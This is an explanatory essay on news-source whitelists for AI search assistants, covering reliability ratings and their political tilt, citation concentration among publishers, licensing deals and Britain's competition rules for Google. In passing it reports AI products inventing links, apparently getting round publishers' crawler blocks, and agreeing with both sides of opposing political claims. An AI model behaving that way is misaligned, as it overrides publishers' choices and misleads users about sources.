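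High agreement among raters shows that their ratings aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that they are accurate, because raters can share mistakes. They look for similar things, such as corrections and named owners, and they read one another's work. In Wikipedia's 2022 discussion of Fox News, one editor cited a new NewsGuard rating as part of the case for deprecating the site. If Wikipedia and NewsGuard then agree about Fox, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations. Raters don't always trust one another, though. Wikipedia's editors consider Ad Fontes Media, which publishes a well-known chart of media bias, generally unreliable, and they couldn't agree about its competitor AllSides.

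Agreement on how publishers rank also doesn't settle which scores count as reliable. Three studies that use the combined score give different cutoffs. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) counts a site as high-quality above 0.5. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) mentions 0.6 as the threshold that matches NewsGuard's standard. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) requires more than 0.66 for "reliable" and calls anything from 0.33 to 0.66 "questionable". A newspaper that scores 0.55 would meet the first cutoff but not the other two.

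Small changes can have a large effect because many sites score close to these lines. The median score was 0.63 among the news sites that the 2026 study found on the messaging service Telegram. Raising a whitelist's cut-off from 0.6 to 0.66 would therefore reduce the share of these sites it admits from more than half to less than half.

Many sources have no score. In the study of AI search systems, ratings were available for only 71.5 per cent of the news sites the systems cited. The rated sites were the more popular ones and accounted for 80.8 per cent of news citations, but a strict whitelist based on the scores would still remove the other 19.2 per cent, even though no one had judged those sources to be bad.

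### Language models as raters

A language model could rate the remaining sites much faster than people can. *NewsBench* (2026), which describes a test of chatbots by the evaluation firm Forum AI, measured how well an AI judge reproduces experts' verdicts. The experts sorted sources into six quality tiers and separately marked state-controlled ones.

The researchers measured the experts' agreement with alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Independent experts reached 0.83 on the six tiers but only 0.69 on state control, although that sounds like a simpler question. Ownership can be hard to interpret, since a government may fund a public broadcaster without controlling it.

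The AI judge's macro F1 score was 0.75 on the six tiers and 0.95 on state control, where 1 is a perfect match. DeVerna and colleagues used the same measure for political fact-checking. The judge seems good enough to flag state media for a person to check. Whether it could run a whitelist depends on which tiers it confuses. Confusing the top two would do no harm if the list admits both, but a mistake across the cut-off would wrongly admit or exclude a publisher. The score for all six tiers doesn't separate these two kinds of mistake.

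Models are scored against the expert labels, so a model that copied the experts' errors would score higher than one that corrected them. Agreement among the experts can also rise without anyone learning more about the sources. On one set of examples, their agreement on the tiers (alpha) rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the researchers rewrote the instructions. Clearer rules make raters more consistent, which helps a publisher who wants equal treatment, but raters can still apply a bad rule consistently.

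### Left and right

Conservatives have long said that ratings punish them for their politics. In early 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, claimed that Wikipedia "effectively blacklists" all right-leaning media. It contrasted Breitbart, the Daily Caller and Newsmax, which editors reject, with the Atlantic, the Guardian and Mother Jones, which they accept.

Taken literally, the claim is false. The Wikipedian names a dozen or so accepted publications that lean right, are libertarian or write for business readers, among them the Wall Street Journal, the Telegraph, the Economist and Reason. Among outlets on the left, editors have deprecated Occupy Democrats and the Grayzone, and they rate AlterNet and the Daily Kos as generally unreliable. But the Wikipedian concedes that the complaint about favouring left-leaning sources "isn't entirely baseless".

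Expert ratings in general show a moderate political tilt. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* reports a correlation of −0.35 between news sites' ideology scores and their quality scores. If higher ideology scores mean further right, as is usual, right-leaning sites tend to get lower quality ratings. But ideology accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in quality scores (0.35²), so a site's politics is a poor guide to its rating. The study also found two clusters of sites with high or fairly high ratings near the political centre, which suggests that distance from the centre, as well as being on the right, may be linked to lower ratings.

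One reading is that the outlets differ in accuracy. The Wikipedian supports this view with lists of false stories. Editors deprecated the Daily Caller in 2019 for publishing "false or fabricated information", and Newsmax settled a lawsuit over false claims about the 2020 election. The blog also argues more broadly that American conservative media have always put commentary ahead of reporting. But a list of one side's errors doesn't give an error rate, and neither does Sanger's list of stories that mainstream outlets got wrong. The Wikipedian admits that the New York Times and CNN have had scandals too, but replies that what matters is whether an outlet corrects itself.

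The other reading is that raters use standards that suit one kind of outlet, or apply the same standards more strictly to people they disagree with. A site that mixes news with opinion can lose points without printing anything false, and raters may look harder for mistakes in outlets they dislike. Sanger's claim that conservative editors have left Wikipedia has some support. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found that Wikipedia's decisions on contested subjects led some editors who were more supportive of conservatism, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience to leave, though he treats these editors as a single group.

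To separate the readings, researchers would need an error rate for each outlet that doesn't depend on its reputation. They could draw articles at random from outlets across the spectrum, remove the names, and have a politically mixed panel check every factual claim. They could then estimate:

rating = a + b × error rate + c × political lean

Here a is a starting level, b is how much each extra error lowers the rating, and c is how much political lean changes it among outlets with the same error rate. If c is close to zero, the tilt reflects accuracy. If right-leaning outlets get lower ratings than left-leaning ones with the same error rate, the raters are responding to something other than accuracy. In a hypothetical case, two outlets each get three claims in a hundred wrong, but one scores 80 and the other 60. A defender of the ratings would have to justify the 20-point gap by some other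 standard, such as how quickly each outlet corrects errors or whether it discloses its owners.

Even this test would miss some disputes. An outlet can mislead by ignoring a story, and an opinionated article reveals its outlet's politics even with the name removed. No such study appears in the debate over Wikipedia's list, where both sides argue from examples.

Two findings offer modest evidence that source ratings are not purely political prejudice. According to the Facebook study, earlier measures based on audiences agree well with the experts' combined score, although audiences may simply trust names they know. Forum AI recruited its experts from both parties, and they still agreed closely on the quality of sources. However, those experts included former cabinet officials and senior journalists, and a critic of established institutions might object that they all belong to such institutions.

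### Whether open search brings in more views

If ratings lean one way, a whitelist built from them could narrow the opinions an assistant reports. The evidence for this is thin. Blocking eight platforms in Co-STORM barely changed a measure of source diversity, and the Free Beacon's trial of NewsGuard AI covered fewer than ten answers. Much better evidence suggests that open search, the alternative to a whitelist, doesn't deliver as many views as it could.

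Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that draws only on Reddit discussions. The tool in effect has a whitelist with one entry, a site where almost anyone can write. The researchers turned real posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 questions and asked the tool each one three times. They then collected the threads it had used, which contained 14.68 million comments, and compared the comments it chose with those it passed over.

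A typical answer from the tool combined posts from about seven communities, and fewer than a fifth of the posts came from the community where the question first appeared. Within each thread, however, the tool strongly favoured comments that were already popular. The median chosen comment scored higher than 91 per cent of its thread, compared with 45 per cent for the median comment that was not chosen. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 per cent of all comments but 0.53 per cent of the chosen ones. The tool also preferred early comments, which have more time to collect votes.

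Some of this is reasonable, since people vote down comments that are wrong or abusive. Goyal and colleagues measured the comments' popularity and style but not their opinions, so they can't say how many distinct views were left out. But they found that comments Reddit had marked as controversial were less likely to be chosen even after they controlled for score and position, which suggests that some disagreement was lost along with the bad advice.

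The comments no longer sounded like different people once they were used in the answers. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 per cent of the words in the quoted comments and 0.06 per cent of the words in the answers. An answer can thus present one patient's experience of a drug as a general statement about the drug.

General-purpose assistants rarely cited Reddit, even when answering questions taken from it. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search available, and only 18 of the 4,932 citations (0.4 per cent) went to Reddit. The models cited sites such as the US tax authority, Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic far more often. Although they could search the whole web, for these questions they behaved much as if they had been given a whitelist of institutions. When searching was optional, GPT-5 searched for only a fifth of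 the questions and GPT-4o-mini for fewer than one in 25, so most answers came from training alone.

Chatbots' political answers can lean left or right even when the search is open. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that almost a quarter of 12,542 answers from four chatbots failed its neutrality test. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. Sources can't explain all of this, because the chatbots also differed in how they responded to opposing claims about voter ID laws. When Forum AI gave them the claim that these laws protect democracy and, separately, the claim that they threaten it, ChatGPT agreed with both, while Grok took the right-wing position each time.

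In the same test, good sources did not guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the best average source quality of the four products, but 41 per cent of its answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT made errors in about 9 per cent of its answers, although 51 per cent of its answers on foreign policy cited a state-controlled outlet. Four products are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many ways besides their sources. Still, Claude's errors included quotations credited to the wrong member of Congress, a mistake that a model can make even when the article it uses is accurate.

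Open search also brings in sources that add a commercial interest more than a viewpoint. More than 45 per cent of the answers cited a commercial source such as a retailer, bank or consultancy. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, which sells ammunition. Forum AI preferred answers that relied on opinion polls and court documents. A whitelist could easily replace Ammo.com with sources like these, and in this case that would probably give a more accurate picture of what liberals think.

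### Grokipedia's sources

Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, shows what can happen when a model chooses sources without Wikipedia's rules. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 85.3 per cent of its controversial pages cite a generally unreliable source, against 53 per cent of Wikipedia's. But this gap may exaggerate the difference in standards, because a page with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. If both encyclopedias took one citation in 50 from such sources, a page with 40 citations would include at least one 55 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), and a page with 100 citations 87 per cent of the time. These page lengths are invented, but they would produce almost the whole gap with no difference in standards. It would be fairer to compare the share of all citations that go to unreliable sources than the share of pages that contain one.

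Length is a much weaker excuse for Grokipedia's 42 citations of the white nationalist forum Stormfront. An encyclopedia might cite the forum to document what its members believe, so a reader would need to check how each article uses it. Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia. An assistant that blocks Stormfront but can still retrieve Grokipedia may repeat the forum's claims and cite an encyclopedia for them.

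## Do whitelists concentrate power among publishers?

Even fair ratings could leave a few publishers with most of an assistant's readers. People often conflate three kinds of power when they argue about this. The first is a publisher's share of attention, which is how often assistants cite it and how many people read it as a result. The second is its bargaining position, which determines what an AI company will pay to use its work. The third is the list keeper's power over the other two, since a publisher removed from the list gets no citations and has little to sell to AI companies.

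### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each publisher's share of the market and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index, H, is 1 if one publisher has the whole market and close to 0 if many small publishers divide it. (Regulators often write shares as percentages, which gives a maximum of 10,000.) Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized publishers that would produce the same concentration.

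Suppose five large publishers each get 10 per cent of an assistant's citations and fifty small ones each get 1 per cent. The index is 5 × 0.10² + 50 × 0.01², or 0.055. The table shows the effect of different whitelists, assuming the remaining publishers keep their relative sizes.

| Publishers on the list | Index | Equivalent number of equal publishers |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 0.055 | 18 |
| All but two small ones | 0.057 | 18 |
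| All but one large one | 0.056 | 18 |
| Five large and 25 small | 0.093 | 11 |
| Only the five large ones, now at 20% each | 0.20 | 5 |

The effect depends much more on how much attention the excluded publishers had than on their number. Removing small publishers with a combined share of r multiplies the index by about 1 ÷ (1 − r)². A list of thousands might exclude a huge number of sites that together get 2 per cent of citations, which would raise the index by only 4 per cent. But a long list could also raise the index by as much as 53 per cent if it removed the unrated sites that received 19.2 per cent of news citations in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*.

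Counting by outlet can hide concentration because one company may own several outlets. If two of the five large publishers had the same owner, the index calculated by owner would be 0.075 with all publishers included and 0.28 with only the five.

The index also does not reflect who the large publishers are. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) estimates the index for 77 countries from website traffic. Britain's index is 0.188, of which the BBC's 40 per cent share accounts for 0.16. Few British readers would consider an assistant improved by dropping the BBC, but doing so would cut the index to roughly 0.08 if everything else stayed in proportion.

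### Search engines and popular sites

Search without a whitelist already concentrates attention, and in the 2000s computer scientists debated how much. Google ranked pages partly by their incoming links, so popular pages appeared first and more people found and linked to them. *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* (Cho and Roy, 2004) compared two downloads of 154 websites, made seven months apart. The 20 per cent of pages with the most links gained about 70 per cent of the new ones, while the bottom 60 per cent gained almost none.

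Those counts don't show that search engines were the cause, so Cho and Roy compared two theoretical models. In the first, people discover pages only by following links, and in the second, only through a search engine that ranks pages by popularity. A new page took 60 times as long to become popular in the second model.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested this reasoning against data on how many people visited 28,164 pages. They looked for a relationship of the form:

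traffic ∝ (number of incoming links)^γ

If people only followed links, γ would be 1, and a page with ten times as many links would get ten times the traffic. Cho and Roy's search model implies a γ of at least 1.8, which would give that page at least 63 times the traffic. The measured γ was about 0.8 over much of the range, which corresponds to roughly six times the traffic, less than either model predicted.

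Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that people search for specific things. A query about an unusual subject matches few pages, and the most popular sites are often not among them. Their traffic figures came from users of a single browser toolbar, and they acknowledge other possible explanations, but the model reproduced the data well once they added specific queries.

Assistants send specific queries, which should help small sites. A village newspaper can outrank the New York Times on a question about the village council, but a strict whitelist that omits the village paper keeps it out of the results.

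News search results were nevertheless quite concentrated. In *Search as News Curator*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019) examined Google's Top Stories box, which shows news articles prominently among the search results. Over a month in late 2017, they chose searches about current hard news, repeated each one every minute for 24 hours, and collected 6,302 links. Twenty news sources received more than half of the impressions, counted as each appearance of a link in the box.

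Diakopoulos reports in Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019) that CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post together received 23 per cent of impressions. The average query returned articles from 19 sources, but a few sources could still receive most of the impressions. A search for Rex Tillerson, then the US secretary of state, returned articles from 38 sources, two of which received 75 per cent of the impressions.

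An appearance in the box was also valuable. Diakopoulos and Trielli's statistical model predicts that an hour in the middle position would raise an article's traffic from Google by 15.5 per cent. They estimate very roughly that the box increased CNN's traffic from Google by 24 per cent and NPR's by 3.7 per cent. The audit can't explain why some outlets dominated, though publishing more stories or publishing them faster may be part of the reason.

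### News citations in AI answers

AI products differ widely in how many outlets they rely on. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* examined conversations from March to May 2025 in which people compared answers from 12 search models. Twenty outlets received 67.3 per cent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9 per cent for Google's and 28.5 per cent for Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8 per cent of OpenAI's news citations.

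The published shares imply an index of about 0.08 for OpenAI's models and no more than about 0.012 for the others. An assistant that cited only 20 whitelisted outlets, all equally, would have an index of 0.05. Citations by OpenAI's models were already more concentrated than that without any announced whitelist.

Citing more pages per answer doesn't necessarily bring in a wider range of publishers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured citations to both news and other websites. ChatGPT cited the most sources per answer, 14.7 on average, but its citations were also the most unequally distributed across sites. Its Gini index was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for Copilot, on a scale where 0 means all sites get equal numbers of citations and values near 1 mean a few sites get nearly all of them.

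For each country and AI product, Carragher divided the concentration of citations among outlets by the concentration of visits to outlets. A ratio above 1 means that the product's citations are more concentrated than readers' visits. The table gives the median ratio across countries.

| Product | By outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
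| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Gemini is the most concentrated here, whereas OpenAI's models were the most concentrated in the 2025 data. The rankings aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different questions and Carragher measured each country separately against its own traffic. His main question set was in English and weighted towards the United States. Some extra concentration may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources.

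The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the products don't simply favour the biggest outlets. Citations were more concentrated than traffic, and the gap was wider where ownership was more dispersed, so the countries with the most varied news markets may have the most to lose.

Carragher considers what would happen if all search traffic in the United States passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers followed their citations. Concentration by owner would rise by 33.3 per cent. By comparison, Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raises it by 9.9 per cent. This scenario is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that readers' visits will match the citations, and Carragher cites an estimate that people click only about one AI citation in twenty.

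The market is therefore already uneven without a whitelist. A whitelist could reduce concentration if it led an assistant to use many approved local papers that it now leaves out, or increase it if the assistant used Reuters even more often. A developer could find out which happens by calculating the index for the same questions with and without the list.

### Licensing as an unannounced whitelist

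AI companies pay to license some publishers' articles. If an assistant then favours those publishers, the licensing deals work like an unannounced whitelist of publishers chosen partly on price.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a licensing deal, in 58 per cent of its answers. It never used the Daily Mail, and it used the Sun in only 1 per cent of answers, GB News in 3 per cent and the Telegraph in 4 per cent. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that on average a tool gave 34 per cent of its journalistic citations to one news brand. That brand alone would contribute about 0.12 to the index.

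The pattern is consistent with paid deals increasing a publisher's citations, but IPPR's test can't establish that they do. The Guardian is free to read online, which makes it easy to cite with or without a deal. A better test would follow publishers' shares of citations before and after they sign deals, and compare them with similar publishers that don't.

The BBC, Britain's most popular news source, didn't appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini. In ChatGPT's case this was mainly the BBC's decision. OpenAI said in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News that don't want ChatGPT to use their content. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36 per cent of its answers even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. The BBC had threatened to sue Perplexity the year before for using its content without permission.

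Users can't tell from an answer whether the developer excluded a publisher or the publisher blocked the developer's crawler, but the difference affects who has bargaining power. A developer uses its control of the list when it leaves out a newspaper that wants to be included. A newspaper that blocks the crawler is withholding something the developer may need, and it can offer to lift the block in return for payment, but it has this leverage only if the developer respects the block.

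A deal doesn't guarantee that the assistant will credit the publisher correctly. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on articles from 20 publishers. Some of the publishers had deals with AI companies, some were suing them, and some blocked their crawlers. In each of 1,600 queries, the researchers gave a tool an extract from an article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

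Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that licensing deals provided "no guarantee of accurate citation". The tools it tested invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites, and several seemed to get around publishers' blocks. The test is weak evidence of how often licensed publishers appear in ordinary answers, because the tools are now old and few people ask an assistant to identify an article from an extract. But it does show that an assistant can have permission to use an article and still send the reader elsewhere.

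In a Canadian test of more ordinary use, researchers asked AI models with web access about 140 recent articles from seven of the country's outlets. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit*, the models linked to Canadian news sites in 29 to 69 per cent of responses but named the outlet that did the reporting in only 1 to 16 per cent. In 54 to 81 per cent of cases, the answer covered enough of the article to replace it. A publisher on a whitelist could therefore supply much of an assistant's news without many readers learning its name.

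### Who needs whom

What a publisher can charge depends on what each side would lose without a deal. Let A be the value that an AI company gets from using the publisher's work, and P the value that the publisher gets from appearing in the answers. In the economist John Nash's standard model of bargaining, two equally matched sides split their combined gain equally, so the company pays the publisher:

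payment = (A − P) ÷ 2

Suppose a national newspaper's reporting is worth £100,000 a year to an AI company, and being on the company's whitelist brings the newspaper readers and publicity worth £40,000. If the company pays the newspaper £30,000, each side is £70,000 better off. For a small site whose stories other outlets also carry, the reporting might be worth £1,000 to the company and the listing £5,000 to the site. To split the benefit equally, the site would pay the company £2,000, and it would still gain £3,000. These figures are invented, but they show how a whitelist could provide income to large publishers while charging small ones.

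A short whitelist should make an assistant rely more on each publisher on it, because the assistant has fewer substitutes. This effect depends on who controls the list. A developer that controls its own can add a rival if a listed newspaper asks for too much, but a developer bound by an outside firm's list can't. If assistants become the main way people reach the news, publishers will also rely more on assistants and will have to accept less.

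Publishers can strengthen their position by negotiating together. If two newspapers cover the same stories, an assistant loses little when one withdraws but a lot when both do. IPPR recommends collective licensing deals that include a wide range of publishers. A bargaining group could also keep newcomers out, so its value to small outlets depends on whether it admits any publisher that meets its publicly stated terms.

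### Competition rules on Google's AI answers

Publishers have particular difficulty bargaining with Google, which collects their pages for ordinary search and can also use them in AI answers. If a publisher can't refuse to appear in the answers without risking all its traffic from Google search, it has little hope of being paid.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took up this problem under a new law that lets it set rules for dominant digital firms. Its first such rules, imposed on 3 June 2026, apply to Google. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) says publishers had too little choice over how Google used their search content in its AI, too little information about that use, and poor attribution. The rules give the same rights to anyone who makes content available on the web, from a small blog to the BBC.

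Under the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI training and from "grounding", which means using retrieved pages to write or check an answer. It may not punish them for this by lowering their rank in ordinary search results. It must also attribute content clearly and tell publishers how often their pages appear in its AI search features and how often people click on them. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to add a control over individual pages.

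In the bargaining formula, the rules remove ordinary search traffic from P. The CMA expects this to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals". But the rules don't require Google to pay anyone, and a small outlet may still have too little to offer to get a deal. The CMA says it will work on further measures if publishers need them to get "a fair exchange of value".

Many publishers had wanted separate controls for training and grounding, and several had wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They argued that Google could otherwise bundle a use they wanted with one they didn't. The CMA wasn't convinced that finer controls were necessary. The PPA, which represents magazine publishers, welcomed the rules but said they left out some of its key recommendations.

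The European Commission is looking at similar questions in an antitrust case separate from its inquiry into Google's rules on rented pages. The case opened on 9 December 2025 (Sinico, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*, 2025). The Commission is concerned that Google may have used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*). The European Publishers Council added a formal complaint in February 2026 (PYMNTS, *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI*, 2026). The Commission has no legal deadline, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026.

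Neither authority has dealt with whitelists specifically. The British rules let a publisher leave Google's AI answers but don't give it a right to be included, and they don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### New and small outlets

A new outlet can't build a record without readers, but a rating firm may require a record before listing it. Open search at least gives the outlet a chance to reach readers on subjects that nobody else covers.

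Google bars Reddit's "not safe for work" communities from its AI Overviews but still shows them in ordinary search results. This offers an unusual way to measure what sources lose when they are excluded. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) used data on 105,012 communities to compare the barred ones with those that AI Overviews can use, before and after Google expanded the feature to more countries in August 2024.

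Daily comments rose 12.0 per cent in the permitted communities relative to the barred ones. Small and mid-sized communities had the largest proportional gains, which supports the case for open search. Gains were also largest in communities where people shared opinions and experiences, since a short summary can't replace a full discussion. These gains mostly disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page.

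Reddit comments are a poor guide to a newspaper's income, and news is closer to the factual material that a summary can replace. Zhang and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 per cent. They also cite a study in which people who adopted AI models searched less, and smaller websites suffered most of the resulting loss in browsing. A local newspaper could therefore lose readers whether or not an assistant's whitelist includes it.

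Supporters of licensing reply that exposure is worth little to publishers if nobody clicks, and that money from AI companies could keep reporters employed. IPPR says news publishers expect to lose 43 per cent of their search engine traffic over three years. NewsGuard AI similarly plans to share revenue with the publishers it cites. A whitelist that pays publishers might therefore support more journalism than an open search that pays nobody.

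But payment by citation favours publishers that already have the most attention. In the example with 55 publishers, a fund of £1 million would pay each large publisher £100,000 and each small one £10,000. If only the five large publishers were on the list, each would get £200,000 and the other fifty nothing. If an assistant cites a copy of a local paper's investigation, the money goes to the site that copied it. A fund could instead guarantee a minimum to every qualifying outlet or pay extra to whoever first reported a story, though it would then have to establish who that was.

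Lyall reports in *AI news should carry nutrition labels, UK thinktank urges* that IPPR warned licensing deals could favour large outlets over local ones and wouldn't by themselves sustain a healthy supply of news. IPPR also wants public money for investigative and local reporting. Public funding would make publishers less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on the government, which is a risk where ministers can punish critical coverage.

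### Rules for whoever keeps the list

Users are unlikely to switch products because of which publishers an assistant's whitelist includes. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* examined 1,534 comparisons in which people chose between two answers that both cited news. Neither the quality nor the politics of the cited outlets had a measurable effect on which answer they preferred. Protection for publishers will therefore probably have to come from rules that developers adopt or regulators impose.

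Published criteria would show outlets how to qualify. They should include the cutoff as well as the standards, since raters disagree most about the cutoff. A developer could also publish the concentration index for its citations, by outlet and by owner, so outsiders could see whether a change to the list had favoured a few companies.

An appeal should go to someone other than whoever made the original decision, and it should have a deadline, because a small outlet may not survive a year without readers. The British rules fall short of this standard. They require Google to explain how publishers can report missing or inaccurate attribution, but the CMA decided against a dedicated complaints procedure. The CMA relies instead on Google's compliance reports and on its own powers to demand evidence. New outlets also need a way to join the whitelist without an appeal. A developer could admit them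 on trial with a low reliability weight and review them after a fixed period.

A regulator could also check the ranking itself. The CMA imposed a fair ranking requirement on Google on 17 June 2026, according to *The tiger awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe. Under the January proposal described in PPC Land's *Britain's watchdog aims for Google's AI*, Google would have to show the CMA that it ranks results fairly, including in AI features. A similar duty could apply to a whitelist, but it would give the regulator some influence over which publishers people read. Having the regulator check that a developer follows its own published criteria is safer than letting the regulator choose them.

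Several competing lists would reduce each keeper's power if the lists differ. Suppose two assistants with equal numbers of users each cite five publishers equally. If the lists share no publishers, the combined index is 0.10. If they are identical, it is 0.20, the same as for one list alone. Carragher found that using several AI products exposes a reader to more variety than using one. But the products' rankings of outlets had a correlation of 0.65, while their shared resemblance to traffic would predict only about 0.26. Competing products may draw on similar search indexes or training data, so readers may have less choice than the number of products suggests.

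The people who rate publishers should also have no stake in the payments. A developer that has paid for one newspaper's archive has a reason to rate it above a rival that wants a new fee, and a rating firm that earns money from listed publishers has a reason to keep the popular ones on the list. Raters could settle the list before anyone negotiates prices, and work without knowing which publishers have signed deals. If the developer then disclosed its deals, outsiders could check whether the assistant cites paid publishers more often than unpaid ones with the same rating.
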